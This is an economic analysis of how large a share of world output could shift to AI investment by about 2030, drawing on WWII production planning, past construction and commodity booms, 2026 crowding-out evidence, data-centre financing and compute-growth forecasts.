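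President Roosevelt created the War Production Board in January 1942 under Donald Nelson, a former executive of the retailer Sears. Nelson soon agreed to let the Army and Navy place orders without his approval. He also set up a small planning committee to look for problems about six months ahead. Time's *Nelson’s Brain Boys* described its chairman, Robert Nathan, as a 33-year-old economist and an "all-out expansionist" on defence. Simon Kuznets, who had developed the American national income statistics, led the committee's research.

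Nathan presented a first estimate on 20 February, according to the Civilian Production Administration's *Minutes of the Planning Committee of the War Production Board* (1946). The analysis converted the list of weapons into dollars, raw materials and workers, and compared the totals with what the whole economy could produce. The estimate for 1942 was a national income of $105–110 billion, of which $40 billion could go to munitions and war construction. For 1943, it was about $125 billion, of which $60 billion could go to the same uses. Soldiers' pay and food would take another $7 billion in 1942 and $10 billion in 1943.

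In December 1941, the military's plans for 1942 totaled about $35 billion, which was within these limits. By February, larger orders for ships, new factories and aid to allies had raised the total to $47 billion. By late March, the plans totaled $62.6 billion for 1942 and $110.1 billion for 1943.

| | 1942 | 1943 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected national income | $105–110 billion | About $125 billion |
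| Feasible munitions and war construction | $40 billion | $60 billion |
| Plans in March 1942 | $62.6 billion | $110.1 billion |
| Munitions produced, without construction | Just over $30 billion | Just under $60 billion |

The plans for 1943 would have taken 88% of the nation's expected income, not counting soldiers' pay and food. Each service had listed what it wanted, and no one had intended the total to be so high. One committee member complained that some of the requirements bore no relation to what the country could produce.

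Nelson at first decided to aim for the higher figure anyway. An impossible target can reduce the number of usable weapons, even if everyone produces as much as they can. Suppose a tank hull takes 3 tonnes of steel and a gun takes 1 tonne. A country with 320 tonnes can make 80 complete tanks. If its factories aim too high and start by making 100 hulls, they have only 20 tonnes left, enough for 20 guns and therefore 20 complete tanks.

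In March 1942, American officers warned that there would be tanks without guns, guns without sights and new plants standing idle for lack of materials, in a passage Harrison quotes in his lecture. Germany had already had this problem in the First World War. In June 1917 its interior minister, Karl Helfferich, complained of finished and half-finished munitions factories that had neither coal nor workers. He believed that Germany would have been making more munitions if it had relied on its existing factories and never begun the munitions programme.

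Over-ordering also hid true demand. According to HistoryNet, procurement agencies signed contracts for more than manufacturers could make with the available materials, and manufacturers then overstated their needs to get a larger share of those materials.

In March, Nathan and the board's chief statistician, Stacy May, proposed cutting the plans for 1942 by $20 billion, to $42.6 billion. Army weapons and ammunition would fall from $15.6 billion to $9.2 billion, and military bases and housing from $8.4 billion to $4.0 billion. They proposed no cuts to planes or merchant ships. They also wanted to cut new factories from $6.5 billion to $4.2 billion, because a factory uses up steel and machine tools long before it produces anything. Nathan and May admitted their cuts were arbitrary. They wanted the services to start from a realistic total and argue about how to divide it before procurement officers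 committed the money Congress had just voted.

The committee also examined President Roosevelt's targets of 60,000 planes in 1942, including 45,000 for combat, and 125,000 in 1943. It called the combat target "wholly impossible" but advised keeping the overall goal of 60,000 for psychological reasons. By Harrison's figures, American factories built 24,900 combat aircraft in 1942.

The armed services resisted. In May, General Brehon Somervell, who ran the Army's supply operations, proposed giving the military more control over production. Kuznets completed a longer study in the summer, and Somervell dismissed it. The two sides clashed openly at board meetings in October. By then the plans for 1943 had fallen to about $93 billion, and in November the Joint Chiefs of Staff cut them to about $80 billion.

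Labour was as much of a limit as materials. Nathan calculated in November that if the armed forces grew to 7.5 million people by the end of 1943, industry would need 4 million workers beyond the normal labour force to meet its schedules. Two of his colleagues argued against a larger army, partly because there were too few ships to carry it overseas. *The size of the U.S. armed forces during World War II* (Edelstein 2001) treats the dispute as the background to a key decision about their size.

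Production in 1943 was much closer to the economists' estimate than to the military's plans. Munitions output was just under $60 billion, or 63% of the $95 billion the services had scheduled in March 1942. The economists' estimate of $60 billion was somewhat too low, since it was meant to include construction. The committee's staff could also be too pessimistic about individual products. In May 1942 a consultant warned that unless shipyards got more steel plate, they would probably complete only 6 to 6.5 million tons of merchant ships that year, against a target of 8 million. They got more plate and delivered about 8 million tons. A high priority could help one programme meet its target, but it took steel from others.

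### The Manhattan Project and Apollo

People who propose a national AI project usually have a much smaller effort in mind. According to *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025), the Manhattan Project cost 0.4% of US GDP at its peak, and NASA cost about 0.8% at the height of the Apollo programme. The same shares of GDP in 2025 would be $122 billion and $244 billion a year, which Berg and Ho used to estimate how much compute a national AI project could buy.

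AI investment in the United States is roughly 2% of GDP in 2026, already about two and a half times NASA's share during Apollo. An Apollo-scale project would therefore affect who controls AI investment more than how much is invested.

Both projects were also small enough to take what they needed from other users. The Manhattan Project could use the AAA rating to go ahead of almost every other wartime buyer, which worked because it needed only a small share of the supply of most materials it ordered. If a government gave the whole AI industry top priority for advanced chips, AI companies would mostly be competing with each other for those chips, all with the same rating.

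### Railways, highways and telecoms

In *Financing the AI Buildout*, Van Nieuwerburgh (2026) compared his projection for American data centres with five earlier construction booms. His estimates of those booms changed noticeably between the March 2026 draft and the version he presented at a Brookings Institution conference in September.

| Boom | Share of US GDP a year, March | Share of US GDP a year, September |
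|---|---|---|
| Canals | – | Below the railways' share |
| Railways | 2.4% (1865–1890) | 2.24% (1870–1890) |
| Electrification | 1.1% (1905–1925) | Below the railways' share |
| Interstate highways | 1.6% (1956–1973) | A little over 1% |
| Telecoms | 0.8% (1996–2003) | A little over 1% |

The March figures come from Van Nieuwerburgh's draft. For September, Prospect's *AI’s railroad to corruption* gives the exact railway figure, and CNA's *Financing of historic AI buildout raises systemic risks in US, researcher says* gives the highway and telecoms figures. The highway estimate fell by about a third between the two versions, so small differences between booms mean little. Railways rank first in both versions, but national accounts for the nineteenth century are much less reliable than modern ones.

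These figures are averages over many years, so they don't show how fast spending rose or how high it went. Vanguard, an American investment company, measured how much investment rose as a share of GDP from the year each of several booms began. Railways and post-war car manufacturing each added about 1.3 percentage points in about five years. Telecoms added about 1.2 points in five to six years, and an oil and gas boom added slightly more in three to four years. AI has added about 1.1 points in three to four years, so it is already among the fastest peacetime booms.

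The fastest of these increased its share of output by about a third of a percentage point a year, while the American war effort increased its share by more than 15 points a year between 1941 and 1943.

The AI boom may be drawing resources from other construction. Annual spending on building data centres in the United States rose by $48 billion in two years, to $85 billion, while the value of all other construction fell by 8%, according to Indiana Public Media's *Data centers are now the largest financial bet in US history* (2026). Spending on new houses and apartments fell by $29 billion. Data centres and homes compete for electricians and for savings, so data centres have probably displaced some homebuilding. But high mortgage rates and house prices would have held back homebuilding anyway, and these totals don't show how much of the fall was due to each cause.

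### Australia's mining boom

From about 2003, China's demand for steel drove up the prices of iron ore and coal, and mining companies in Australia rushed to expand. The price of Australia's mining exports more than tripled in ten years. Mining investment rose from about 2% of GDP to about 8%, an increase almost five times as large as those in the American booms that Vanguard examined.

Australia could do this partly because it was a small part of the world economy. It imported much of the machinery, and Asian shipyards built large sections of its gas plants. Foreign companies supplied much of the money. Very high pay attracted workers from other regions and from abroad.

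The exchange rate moved resources out of other industries without any government order. The Australian dollar rose from about 60 American cents at the start of 2003 to more than a dollar in 2011. This made imported equipment cheaper for mining companies, but made Australian manufactured goods, university courses and hotel rooms more expensive for foreign customers. Factories, universities and hotels grew more slowly or shrank, which left more workers for the mines.

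Costs still rose sharply where projects competed for the same crews. Gorgon, a natural gas project off the coast of Western Australia, had a budget of US$37 billion when its owners approved it in 2009. By the end of 2013, the estimate was US$54 billion for the same planned capacity. A stronger Australian dollar, high wages and low productivity on a remote island account for part of the overrun. The project's first shipment left in March 2016, more than a year late. Gorgon was one of the worst cases, and the average mine did better.

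Iron ore supply took about a decade to catch up with demand. Prices began to climb around 2004 and peaked at nearly $190 a tonne in 2011. By 2015 Australia was exporting about four times as much ore as in 2003, and the price was below $60. Mining investment had already started to fall by then because the new mines were finished, and they needed far fewer people to run than to build.

### Oil and gas investment in the 2000s

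The oil and gas boom is a closer match for AI in one respect, because it was worldwide. Companies everywhere wanted more drilling rigs, engineers and steel pipe at the same time, so they could not import them from a region without a boom.

International Energy Agency estimates suggest that world spending on finding and developing oil and gas roughly tripled between 2000 and 2007, to nearly $400 billion. That was about 0.7% of gross world product, close to AI's share in 2026. The cost of a given project rose by about 90% over the same years, so real investment rose to only about 1.6 times its 2000 level. About 70% of the extra spending went on higher costs.

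General inflation of about 20% in the United States over the period accounts for some of this. Relative to other goods, spending rose 2.5-fold and costs rose 1.6-fold. Real investment also rose 1.6-fold, which implies a supply elasticity of about 1. This matches Goolsbee's disputed estimate for American equipment.

This is still a rough measure. China's construction boom raised the price of steel for every industry, and oil companies were moving to deeper water and more difficult fields, where each barrel costs more to develop. Both would make supply look less elastic than it was. But suppliers had seven years to respond, and the elasticity over two or three years was probably lower.

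The higher costs dipped in the recession of 2009, then rose again until 2014, when the price of oil fell by about half. By then American companies had learned to extract large amounts of oil from shale, which had contributed almost nothing ten years earlier. Much of the relief therefore came from a different technology, and more rigs of the existing kind might not have been enough.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

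AI's share of GDP is a poor guide to how much further it can expand, because AI can take a small share of output while using a large share of a scarce input. In 1940 the American military took 2% of output, and the government could convert car factories, steel mills and machine shops, nearly all of which were still producing for civilians. AI also takes about 2% of American output, but it already uses more than half of what TSMC's 3-nanometre factories make.

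Banning civilian products would therefore achieve much less than it did in 1942. Even if governments banned every consumer device, including phones and personal computers, and memory makers could switch every production line, servers and other business equipment would get a one-time increase in memory of only about 40%.

Wartime products were also simpler. A car factory could learn to make tanks or aircraft engines within a year or so, and many of its workers needed only a few weeks of training. Where a weapon depended on a specialised part, the war economy faced the same kind of bottleneck as AI does now. In the spring of 1942, the US Navy planned to receive 31 new submarine chasers in May and more than 20 in each of the next three months. Each needed two diesel engines of a new design, and the planning committee did not expect the factory to make even 20 engines a month, enough for ten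 boats, until later in the year. More steel or money would not have raised that limit. No other factory can take over from ASML the way Ford could take up building bombers, so AI's bottlenecks will probably last longer.

The difference in slack matters most for data-centre construction. When the war effort began, a sixth of the American labour force had no job, and employing them raised total output. The AI boom started when most people who wanted work already had it, so most of its builders have to come from other jobs. If AI raised productivity, total output would grow faster, but that growth would come after the investment and could not supply the workers for it.

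Governments could direct resources by command in an AI boom, which would change who pays. Price controls, for example, would take much of the economic rent away from memory makers, but officials would then have to decide who gets each scarce part. American officials did this badly for more than a year with steel and copper, which are far easier to count and allocate than AI server parts.

Many countries can mobilise at the same time. In 1943, the six great powers together spent about half of their output on the war, calculated from Harrison's shares and GDP estimates for that year. Britain and the Soviet Union received American aid and Germany plundered its neighbours, but not all six drew on the rest of the world in this way. So it is physically possible to devote a high share of world output to goods that ordinary factories can make. For specialised equipment in peacetime, the oil and gas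 boom is better evidence. During that boom, the world paid about three times as much for 1.6 times the investment.

War also gave governments a reason to demand sacrifices, which no investment boom has done. People accepted rationing because they feared defeat, and they expected it to end with the war. The highest shares did not last long. Germany and Japan each devoted about three quarters of output to the war in 1944, and both economies collapsed the following year under bombing, blockade and invasion. Investors in AI need customers with money to spend, and households that have given up much of their consumption to pay for data centres are unlikely to have it.

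## What share of output could move to AI within a few years?

By about 2030, private investors could plausibly put 1.5–3% of gross world product into AI each year, up from 0.6–0.8% in 2026. Governments acting together might raise the share to 4–9%, but only by making households and other industries give up a great deal. Both ranges are rough and depend on where the resources would come from.

### What a larger share would displace

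For the world as a whole, exports and imports cancel out, so:

GWP = consumption + investment + government purchases

In recent years households have consumed roughly 56% of world output. Governments have used about 17% for current services such as schools and armies, and the other 27% has gone to investment, including public investment such as roads. The output that households and governments don't consume is the world's saving, so world saving always equals world investment. A country can invest more than it saves by borrowing abroad, as the United States does, but the world as a whole can't.

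The table shows how much each use of output would have to shrink if it alone made room for AI, starting from an AI share of 0.8%.

| AI share of GWP | Yearly AI investment at 2026 output | Cut in consumption | Or cut in other investment | Or cut in government purchases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | $3.8 trillion | 4% | 8% | 13% |
| 10% | $12.8 trillion | 16% | 35% | 54% |
| 20% | $25.6 trillion | 34% | 73% | More than all of it |

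Economic growth would soften these cuts. The IMF expects the world economy to grow by 3.1% in 2026 and 3.4% in 2027, according to 中国证券报's *IMF小幅上调全球增长预期 AI投资支撑经济韧性* (2026). With world growth of 3.2% a year, output outside AI would grow by 17% over five years if AI's share stayed the same, by 14% if it rose to 3%, and by 6% if it rose to 10%. If AI's share rose to 20%, output outside AI would shrink by 6%.

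Output that moves to AI would most likely come from other investment, because AI companies compete with other investors for loans, machines and builders. But more than half of the world's investment only replaces capital that has worn out. The world invests 27% of GWP a year. If its buildings, machines and infrastructure are worth three times a year's output, this stock has to grow by 9% of GWP a year to keep pace with output growth of 3%, and the other 18% of GWP is replacement. If the stock is worth four times a year's output, replacement takes 15%.

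If AI investment reached 10% of GWP entirely at the expense of other investment, the world's non-AI capital would stop growing. At 20%, that capital would shrink by about 3% a year, because roads, homes and power stations would wear out faster than their owners replaced them.

AI equipment wears out much faster than most capital. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter 2026), a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, assumes that it loses a quarter of its value each year. At that rate, the paper's figures for the five largest builders imply that about $225 billion of the $755 billion forecast for 2026 only replaces older equipment. If AI investment settled at 3% of GWP and output stopped growing, the stock of AI equipment would level off at 12% of GWP. All of the spending would then be replacement, and compute would grow only because newer chips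 provided more of it per dollar.

AI investment would also take a larger share of output in the United States than in the world as a whole. Goldman Sachs expects it to total about $1 trillion worldwide in 2026, with just under $600 billion of that in the United States. TS Lombard puts the American share higher, at 80%. If the United States accounted for 60% of the total, investing 3% of world output in AI would take 7% of US GDP, and investing 10% would take 24%. Investing 20% would take 47%, a larger share of GDP than the country spent on its military in 1943.

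### How resources move to AI

Higher interest rates can free up output for AI investment. When AI companies borrow more, lenders can charge everyone more, and some other borrowers drop out. The first to do so tend to be those buying long-lasting assets. The yearly cost of owning equipment is the return its investors require plus the value it loses. In Wachter and Wachter's figures, that is 15% + 25% = 40% of the purchase price for AI equipment and 5% + 7% = 12% for other capital. One extra percentage point of interest raises the yearly cost by 2.5% for AI equipment and 8% for other capital. In their equations, the amount of capital worth owning would then fall by about 4% in AI and 11% elsewhere.

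Homes last longer than most business equipment, so their buyers are even more sensitive to interest rates. The average American 30-year mortgage rate was 7.21% in late November, according to Business News This Week's *US Construction Spending Rebounds* (2026). Another percentage point would add about $275 to the monthly payment on a $400,000 loan.

The same equations imply that rates would have to rise by roughly 0.7 percentage points to cut other investment by 8%, enough for a 3% AI share. A 35% cut would take roughly 4 points, and a 73% cut roughly 17. These are long-run figures. In the first few years a smaller increase might be enough, because companies can put off replacing old equipment. But many companies pay little attention to modest changes in rates, so the increase needed could be larger.

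Higher interest rates might also persuade households to save more, but people who expect AI to make them much richer in ten years have less reason to save now. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Takeoff Tracker* therefore includes rising real interest rates among its signs of very fast AI-driven growth. It classes real rates as elevated but not clearly outside their historical range. Wachter and Wachter estimate that the prospect of further AI booms could eventually raise the risk-free interest rate by about half a percentage point and the extra return that shareholders demand by about three points.

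A large rise in interest rates would also strain government budgets. The head of the IMF, Kristalina Georgieva, said in October that global public debt might soon exceed 100% of world GDP. At that level, a 4-percentage-point rise in rates would eventually add about 4% of world GDP to governments' yearly interest bills. Interest payments do not use up labour or materials, but governments would have to raise taxes, cut services or borrow more to make them.

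Resources also move when AI companies bid up the price of what they need. 中国证券报 reports that the IMF found the boom has raised demand for capital goods, construction, land, energy and skilled labour before AI has brought broad gains in productivity. A hospital that has to pay more for transformers and electricians may postpone a new wing. Companies that adopt AI add to the pressure by diverting staff and money to reorganising their work. Liberty Street Economics (2026), the New York Fed's research blog, notes that this can raise their costs at first.

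If total spending exceeds what the economy can produce, prices in general rise and central banks raise interest rates. American consumer prices were 3.8% higher in October than a year earlier, or 3.3% higher excluding food and energy, according to The Standard's *Fed survey shows continued economic growth, sticky inflation in recent weeks*. Investors expected the Federal Reserve to raise its policy rate in December from a range of 3.75–4%. Oil prices and tariffs explain part of this inflation, so AI is only one reason for tighter policy.

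A government could instead tax consumption and spend the money on AI. If households kept their total spending the same, a tax of about 4% would free enough output for AI's share to reach 3%. A 10% share would need a tax of 20%, and a 20% share a tax of 52%. A government could also ration materials or stop civilian production, as the great powers did in the Second World War.

### Signs of crowding out in 2026

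Data-centre construction is growing rapidly in the United States while most other building is weak. Spending on data centres reached an annual rate of $105.2 billion in October, almost 94% (about $51 billion) more than a year earlier, according to Census Bureau figures reported by Business News This Week. Total construction spending fell by 1.1% over the same period. Nonresidential construction outside data centres and power fell by 3.7%, according to Contractor's *Nonresidential Construction Spending Rose 0.7% in October*, a loss somewhat smaller than the gain in data centres.

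Much of the decline came from expiring federal subsidies rather than from data centres taking builders, even though the amounts are similar. Factory construction fell by about 22% in a year because subsidies from the CHIPS Act and the 2021 infrastructure law were running out, according to Contractor's *Power, Tariffs and Labor are Reshaping the Nonresidential Construction Market* (2026). The timing also suggests that data centres didn't cause the decline. Private nonresidential construction peaked in April 2025 and fell by more than 7% over the next 14 months, according to Contractor's *Nonresidential Construction Spending Shows Mixed Trends Amid Data Center Boom* (2026), but data centres grew fastest only after March 2026. When data-centre spending rose by another 7.5% in August, factory construction also grew, for the first time since January, according to Contractor's *Data Center Boom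 Drives Nonresidential Construction Growth in August* (2026).

Tariffs and immigration enforcement have held back builders of every kind. Jacobs (2026), in *Data centers are now the fastest-growing part of US construction*, cites an industry survey in which 40% of construction firms had raised their bids because of tariffs and a third said immigration enforcement had affected them. These pressures also raise the cost of data centres, but AI companies can afford the increase more easily than apartment developers can.

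The labour market offers stronger evidence of competition. The Federal Reserve's *The Beige Book* (2026), a survey of local businesses published in September, found that skilled tradespeople were scarce and that the largest pay rises often went to skilled workers in construction and manufacturing. Some regions reported that nonresidential building was heavily concentrated in data centres, while home construction declined. In June, contractors with data-centre projects had 11 months of work waiting and other contractors had 8.5 months, so few of the others can have been idle. Shortages can be worse locally, and an economist quoted by Jacobs warned that once data-centre projects have hired every contractor in a state and its neighbours, the projects can't go any faster.

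Other manufacturers now wait longer for some of the same parts. In the November edition of the survey, the Cleveland Fed reported that data-centre demand had strained supplies of microchips and electrical components, according to The Standard. Lead times had lengthened, and some customers were ordering well in advance. Factories losing their electricity supply to data centres would be even clearer evidence, but the national summary of the September survey includes no reports of this.

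Business investment shows a similar split. In the last quarter of 2025, investment in computers and communications equipment grew by 61% while investment in other equipment fell by 17%, according to an analyst's figures in Fortune (2026). In June, West (2026) told the Senate Banking Committee that businesses were already scaling back their capital spending plans. Some would have done so anyway because of high interest rates and uncertainty about tariffs.

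But the boom has also added to demand in an economy that might otherwise have been weak. Fortune's analyst attributed to AI 0.3 percentage points of the 2.5% average US growth over the first three quarters of 2025, and PIMCO, an investment manager, put the contribution in the first half at about 0.5 points. By these estimates, the economy would still have grown by roughly 2% without AI. They don't support the claim that Van Nieuwerburgh, the finance professor who compared AI with past construction booms, made to Columbia Business School, that the United States would basically be in a recession without data centres. Both estimates also assume that the workers and savings used for AI would otherwise have been idle. AI added less to growth to the extent that it drew them from other projects.

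AI investment has probably delayed other buyers of electrical equipment and displaced some homebuilding, but it explains only a small part of the fall in factory construction. With AI investment at about 2% of US GDP, the harm to other industries is noticeable but still modest. That harm would probably grow faster than AI's share of GDP, because the resources that are easiest to move to AI move first.

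### Financing the build-out

Van Nieuwerburgh estimated the bill for the United States in his September paper for the Brookings Institution. A data-centre campus that uses one gigawatt of power costs about $41 billion. For a typical campus a fifth of that size, he puts the cost at $8.2 billion:

- $5.6 billion for computing equipment
- $2.2 billion for the buildings
- $0.4 billion for power infrastructure

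He expects developers to complete 183 gigawatts by 2032 and another 118 gigawatts later. The work done by 2032 would cost $10.3 trillion, or an average of 3.6% of US GDP a year from 2025 to 2032. About $7.5 trillion of that is for the campuses finished by then, and the rest is early spending on the later ones. His March draft had projected $8.2 trillion, or 2.8% of GDP, at the same cost per gigawatt, so the increase comes from a longer list of projects.

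Spending in 2025 and 2026 was below the average, so later years would have to be above it. Subtracting what the largest companies spent or planned in those two years leaves about $1.5 trillion a year from 2027 to 2032, or roughly 4% of GDP. This looks physically achievable, because 183 gigawatts in eight years is 23 a year, and Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis expected the country to add about 20 in 2026. But the projection assumes that developers build what they have announced and that a gigawatt keeps costing $41 billion. Memory prices rose steeply between the two drafts, and if each gigawatt cost 20% more, the same plan would take 4.4% of GDP.

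Van Nieuwerburgh finds that capital spending by Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle rose from about $97 billion in 2020 to more than $400 billion in 2025. He expects it to pass $800 billion in 2026 and exceed the cash from their operations for the first time. Amazon, Alphabet and Meta together already had negative free cash flow (the cash left after capital spending) in the third quarter. West cites a Morgan Stanley forecast that large technology companies will spend nearly $3 trillion through 2028 but generate only half of that in cash.

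Lenders and outside investors will have to supply the rest. In a typical arrangement, a separate company owns the data centre, borrows most of the cost and leases the building to a technology company. Meta, for example, sold 80% of Hyperion, a two-gigawatt project costing around $30 billion. Van Nieuwerburgh estimated in the March draft that debt often covers 70–80% of the cost of such buildings. If debt covers 75%, a 25% fall in the building's value would wipe out its owners' investment. Chips are riskier collateral because they become obsolete within a few years.

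Long-term commitments make it harder for the companies to change their plans. Microsoft's signed leases that had not yet begun grew from $92.7 billion in June 2025 to $196.6 billion by March 2026, according to Wachter and Wachter. Some start as late as 2031. Amazon has agreed to supply two gigawatts of its own AI chips to OpenAI and five to Anthropic. At Van Nieuwerburgh's cost per gigawatt, campuses for those seven gigawatts would cost almost $290 billion, and their value would depend heavily on these two customers.

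The world saves 27% of GWP, or about $35 trillion a year, and $1.5 trillion is only 4% of that. The obstacle is how much risk savers will accept. In *Financing the AI boom*, a January bulletin from the Bank for International Settlements, Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees (2026) judged the danger to financial stability moderate, but warned that the boom could last only if AI companies met high expectations for their earnings. By late November, doubts that they would had caused a steep fall in share prices.

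### How much profit the spending implies

Wachter and Wachter take the five companies' spending as given and calculate how productive AI would have to be to justify it. By their figures, the companies invested $155 billion in 2022 and could invest $1.09 trillion in 2027. Firms that spend this much risk bankruptcy unless their profits grow to match, so Wachter and Wachter assume managers expect the investment at least to break even.

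Their model divides the US economy into an AI sector and everything else. Each sector's output, Y, depends on its productivity, z, and its capital, K:

Y = z^(1 − α) × K^α

Here α is capital's share of income, set at one third. In this model, if AI becomes twice as productive, companies want twice as much AI capital. Investment of $155 billion a year in equipment that loses a quarter of its value annually implies a stock of $620 billion before the boom. From 2024 to 2027 the five companies' spending adds up to $2.45 trillion, enough to raise the stock about 2.7-fold, to $1.67 trillion, and then maintain it. So the managers must believe that AI has become about 2.7 times as productive.

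Wachter and Wachter then suppose that another jump of the same size has a 50% chance of happening in 2029 and again in 2030.

| Further jumps | Probability | Extra US GDP by 2030 | AI's share of US output | Yearly AI investment afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 5% | 8% | $0.44 trillion |
| One | 50% | 20% | 19% | $1.19 trillion |
| Two | 25% | 58% | 39% | $3.19 trillion |

If no further jump comes, investment falls to 40% of its 2027 level, because companies only need to replace what they have. One more jump would keep it slightly above the 2027 level. A large build-out can therefore be rational but temporary. Even in the most extreme case, yearly investment reaches only $3.19 trillion, or 2.5% of gross world product in 2026.

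High spending shows that managers expect large profits, but they may be wrong. Wachter and Wachter acknowledge that the boom may be a bubble, like the overbuilding of fibre-optic networks in the late 1990s. Competition can also push spending too high, because several companies may each build enough to dominate the same market when only one can.

Wachter and Wachter treat all of the spending as real equipment because general inflation is small by comparison. But higher memory prices alone may account for a third to a half of the latest year's increase in spending, so the real stock of equipment will probably grow less than 2.7-fold. The effect on the productivity estimate is hard to judge, because buyers who accept such prices must still expect high returns. Wachter and Wachter also assume that global investors will supply any amount of capital at a fixed return, so their model can indicate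 how much companies would want to invest, but not whether the world would save enough to fund it.

### Three ceilings

The highest possible share depends on who decides and what sacrifices they will accept. Each range below is for yearly AI investment by about 2030.

| Ceiling | Share of GWP | Amount at 2026 output |
|---|---|---|
| What investors will pay | 1.5–3% | $1.9–3.8 trillion |
| What markets can reallocate without severe price rises | 1.5–4% | $1.9–5.1 trillion |
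| What governments could command | 4–9% | $5–12 trillion |

Investors' existing plans roughly match the lower end of the range. Van Nieuwerburgh's projection implies about $1.5 trillion a year of AI investment in the United States. If that is 60% of the world total, the world would invest $2.5 trillion a year, which is 2% of GWP in 2026 and a somewhat smaller share in 2030, when output will be larger.

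The upper end depends on what AI can earn. Investors who want a 15% return need 40 cents a year for each dollar of equipment, including 25 cents to cover its loss of value. If AI investment held steady at 3% of GWP, the equipment would be worth 12% of GWP, and AI would have to earn 4.8% of GWP after paying for power and staff, or about $6 trillion a year. PIMCO calculated in 2025 that $1.2 trillion of AI revenue drawn entirely from savings on labour would cut American workers' share of national income by 4 points. Their share fell by 5 points from 2000 to 2010, when many factories moved abroad. Steady investment of 10% of GWP would require AI to earn about $20 trillion a year, and 20% would require $41 trillion, or nearly two thirds of the world's wages.

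Investors would go well beyond 3% if AI could clearly do most office work, since part of the world's wage bill would then become revenue for AI companies. Expecting the full $20 trillion would be enough for them to invest, but they would need convincing evidence soon for the money to become working data centres by 2030. The range could also be too high, since disappointing profits would cut investment below its 2026 level, as in Wachter and Wachter's first scenario.

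**What markets can reallocate.** For this range, a price rise is severe if it makes AI equipment more than 50% more expensive than it would have been without the extra demand. With a constant supply elasticity e, prices reach that threshold when spending grows by a factor of 1.5^(1 + e). At an elasticity of 0.5, spending can grow 1.8-fold, which takes AI from 0.8% of GWP to about 1.5%. At an elasticity of 1, close to the estimates for equipment in the 1990s and oil projects in the 2000s, the limit is 1.8% of GWP. At an elasticity of 3, it would be 4%.

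The lower half of the range is more likely, because memory prices have already risen far more than 50% while AI is still below 1% of GWP. The main reason to expect a higher share is that suppliers are responding, and by 2030 they will have had several years to finish the factories they began during the shortage. Data-centre construction spending has already grown faster than some forecasters expected. Jacobs reported a forecast of 23% growth for 2026, about a quarter of the increase that the Census Bureau recorded in the year to October.

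The United States and China together produce 42% of GWP. If their governments directed 10–20% of each country's output to AI, the two would spend 4–8.5% of GWP, and adding other countries' current spending would bring the total to at most 9%. Even the lower end would be extraordinary in peacetime. A typical military build-up adds 2.7% of GDP to defence spending over two and a half years, according to the IMF's *World Economic Outlook, April 2026* (2026), and the IMF warns that such build-ups can crowd out social spending. To reach 10% of GDP, the United States would need an increase about three times as large, and China would need an even larger one.

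Equipment production sets a physical limit near the upper end. Computing hardware makes up about two thirds of the cost of an AI campus, so a 9% share would include hardware worth 6% of GWP. That would be nearly all the equipment the world makes, from tractors to hospital scanners, if the world spends about the same share of its output on equipment as American businesses did in the decades before 1995. A 20% share would need about twice as much hardware, and much of the existing machinery industry can't make advanced chips.

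A 9% share for AI is far below the share that the great powers moved to war in 1943, which was about half of their output, because ordinary factories could make most of what the war required and support for AI construction is much weaker than support for the war was. The Richmond district's September survey, published by the Minneapolis Fed (2026), found that moratoriums on data centres had alarmed businesses around Washington, D.C. A government facing a serious threat might overcome that resistance and spend far more than 9%, but in the first few years much of the extra money would go into chip factories and power stations that had yet to produce anything.

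## How do these limits change forecasts of AI progress?

A new AI model learns from data in a training run, a computation that can occupy many thousands of chips for months. Larger runs have generally produced more capable models, so many forecasts of AI progress estimate how soon a company or government could afford a run of a given size. Limits on AI's share of output affect these forecasts by restricting the money available for training. Money is one of three things that make training runs grow, and the effect of a limit depends on the other two.

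### The three sources of growth

Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, splits the effective compute of the largest training run into three factors:

Effective compute = software efficiency × compute per dollar × spending

When factors multiply, their growth rates add up:

Growth in effective compute = growth in software efficiency + growth in compute per dollar + growth in spending

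The sum is exact if each rate is in orders of magnitude (factors of ten) a year. On this scale, tripling counts as 0.48.

AI spending equals AI's share of output multiplied by total output, so it grows when either one grows. Once the share reaches a cap, spending can grow only as fast as output. If output grows by 3% a year, spending then grows by only about 0.01 orders of magnitude a year.

Suppose AI investment starts at 1% of GWP and grows 70% a year faster than output. The time it takes to reach a cap is:

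Years = ln(cap ÷ starting share) ÷ ln(1.7)

| Cap | Years to reach it | Growth in yearly purchases at constant prices | Growth in yearly purchases at a supply elasticity of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of GWP | 3.0 | 0.70 orders of magnitude | 0.35 |
| 20% of GWP | 5.6 | 1.30 orders of magnitude | 0.65 |

If the cap on AI investment's share of world output were four times higher, the share could keep rising for only 2.6 more years. At a supply elasticity of 1, the amount of equipment grows by half as many orders of magnitude as spending does.

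Software and chips continue to improve after spending reaches the cap. Korinek and McKelvey's figures imply that software efficiency triples each year, and Dwarkesh Patel estimated that better chips multiply compute by 1.4 a year. At those rates, and with output growing 3% a year, effective compute grows by 0.87 orders of magnitude a year before the cap and 0.64 after it, which is about a quarter slower.

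Raising the cap from 5% to 20% would eventually add 0.60 orders of magnitude of spending. Software and chips would provide the same gain in about 11 months, so the higher cap would put AI about 11 months ahead, not 2.6 years. At an elasticity of 1, the lead would be less than six months. These estimates assume that software keeps improving at the same pace when compute grows more slowly, which may well be wrong.

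A cap on yearly spending also takes time to have its full effect, because training runs use chips bought in earlier years as well as new ones. If the stock of chips has been growing quickly and loses 30% of its value a year, it will still grow to two to three times its size after purchases level off, with most of that growth coming within about four years.

### Cotra's cap on a single training run

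In 2020 Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy, a funder now called Coefficient Giving, estimated how much compute it would take to train AI that could transform the economy, and when somebody could afford that much. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* reports that Cotra assumed the most expensive training run would cost $1 billion in 2025 and that this cost would double every two years until 2040. Spending would then grow more slowly until one run cost 1% of the GDP of the largest national economy. After that, it could grow only as fast as that economy, at about 3% a year.

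Cotra estimated how much companies might be willing to spend on a whole project and what share would go to the final training run. She also looked at past megaprojects such as the Manhattan Project, which took 0.4% of US GDP at its peak. Her spending cap, which would be about $326 billion in 2026, was therefore generous by historical standards for a single project.

With these inputs, the model gave a 46% chance that the necessary compute would be affordable by 2050. Cotra's overall median date for transformative AI was also 2050, and she moved it to 2040 in a 2022 update.

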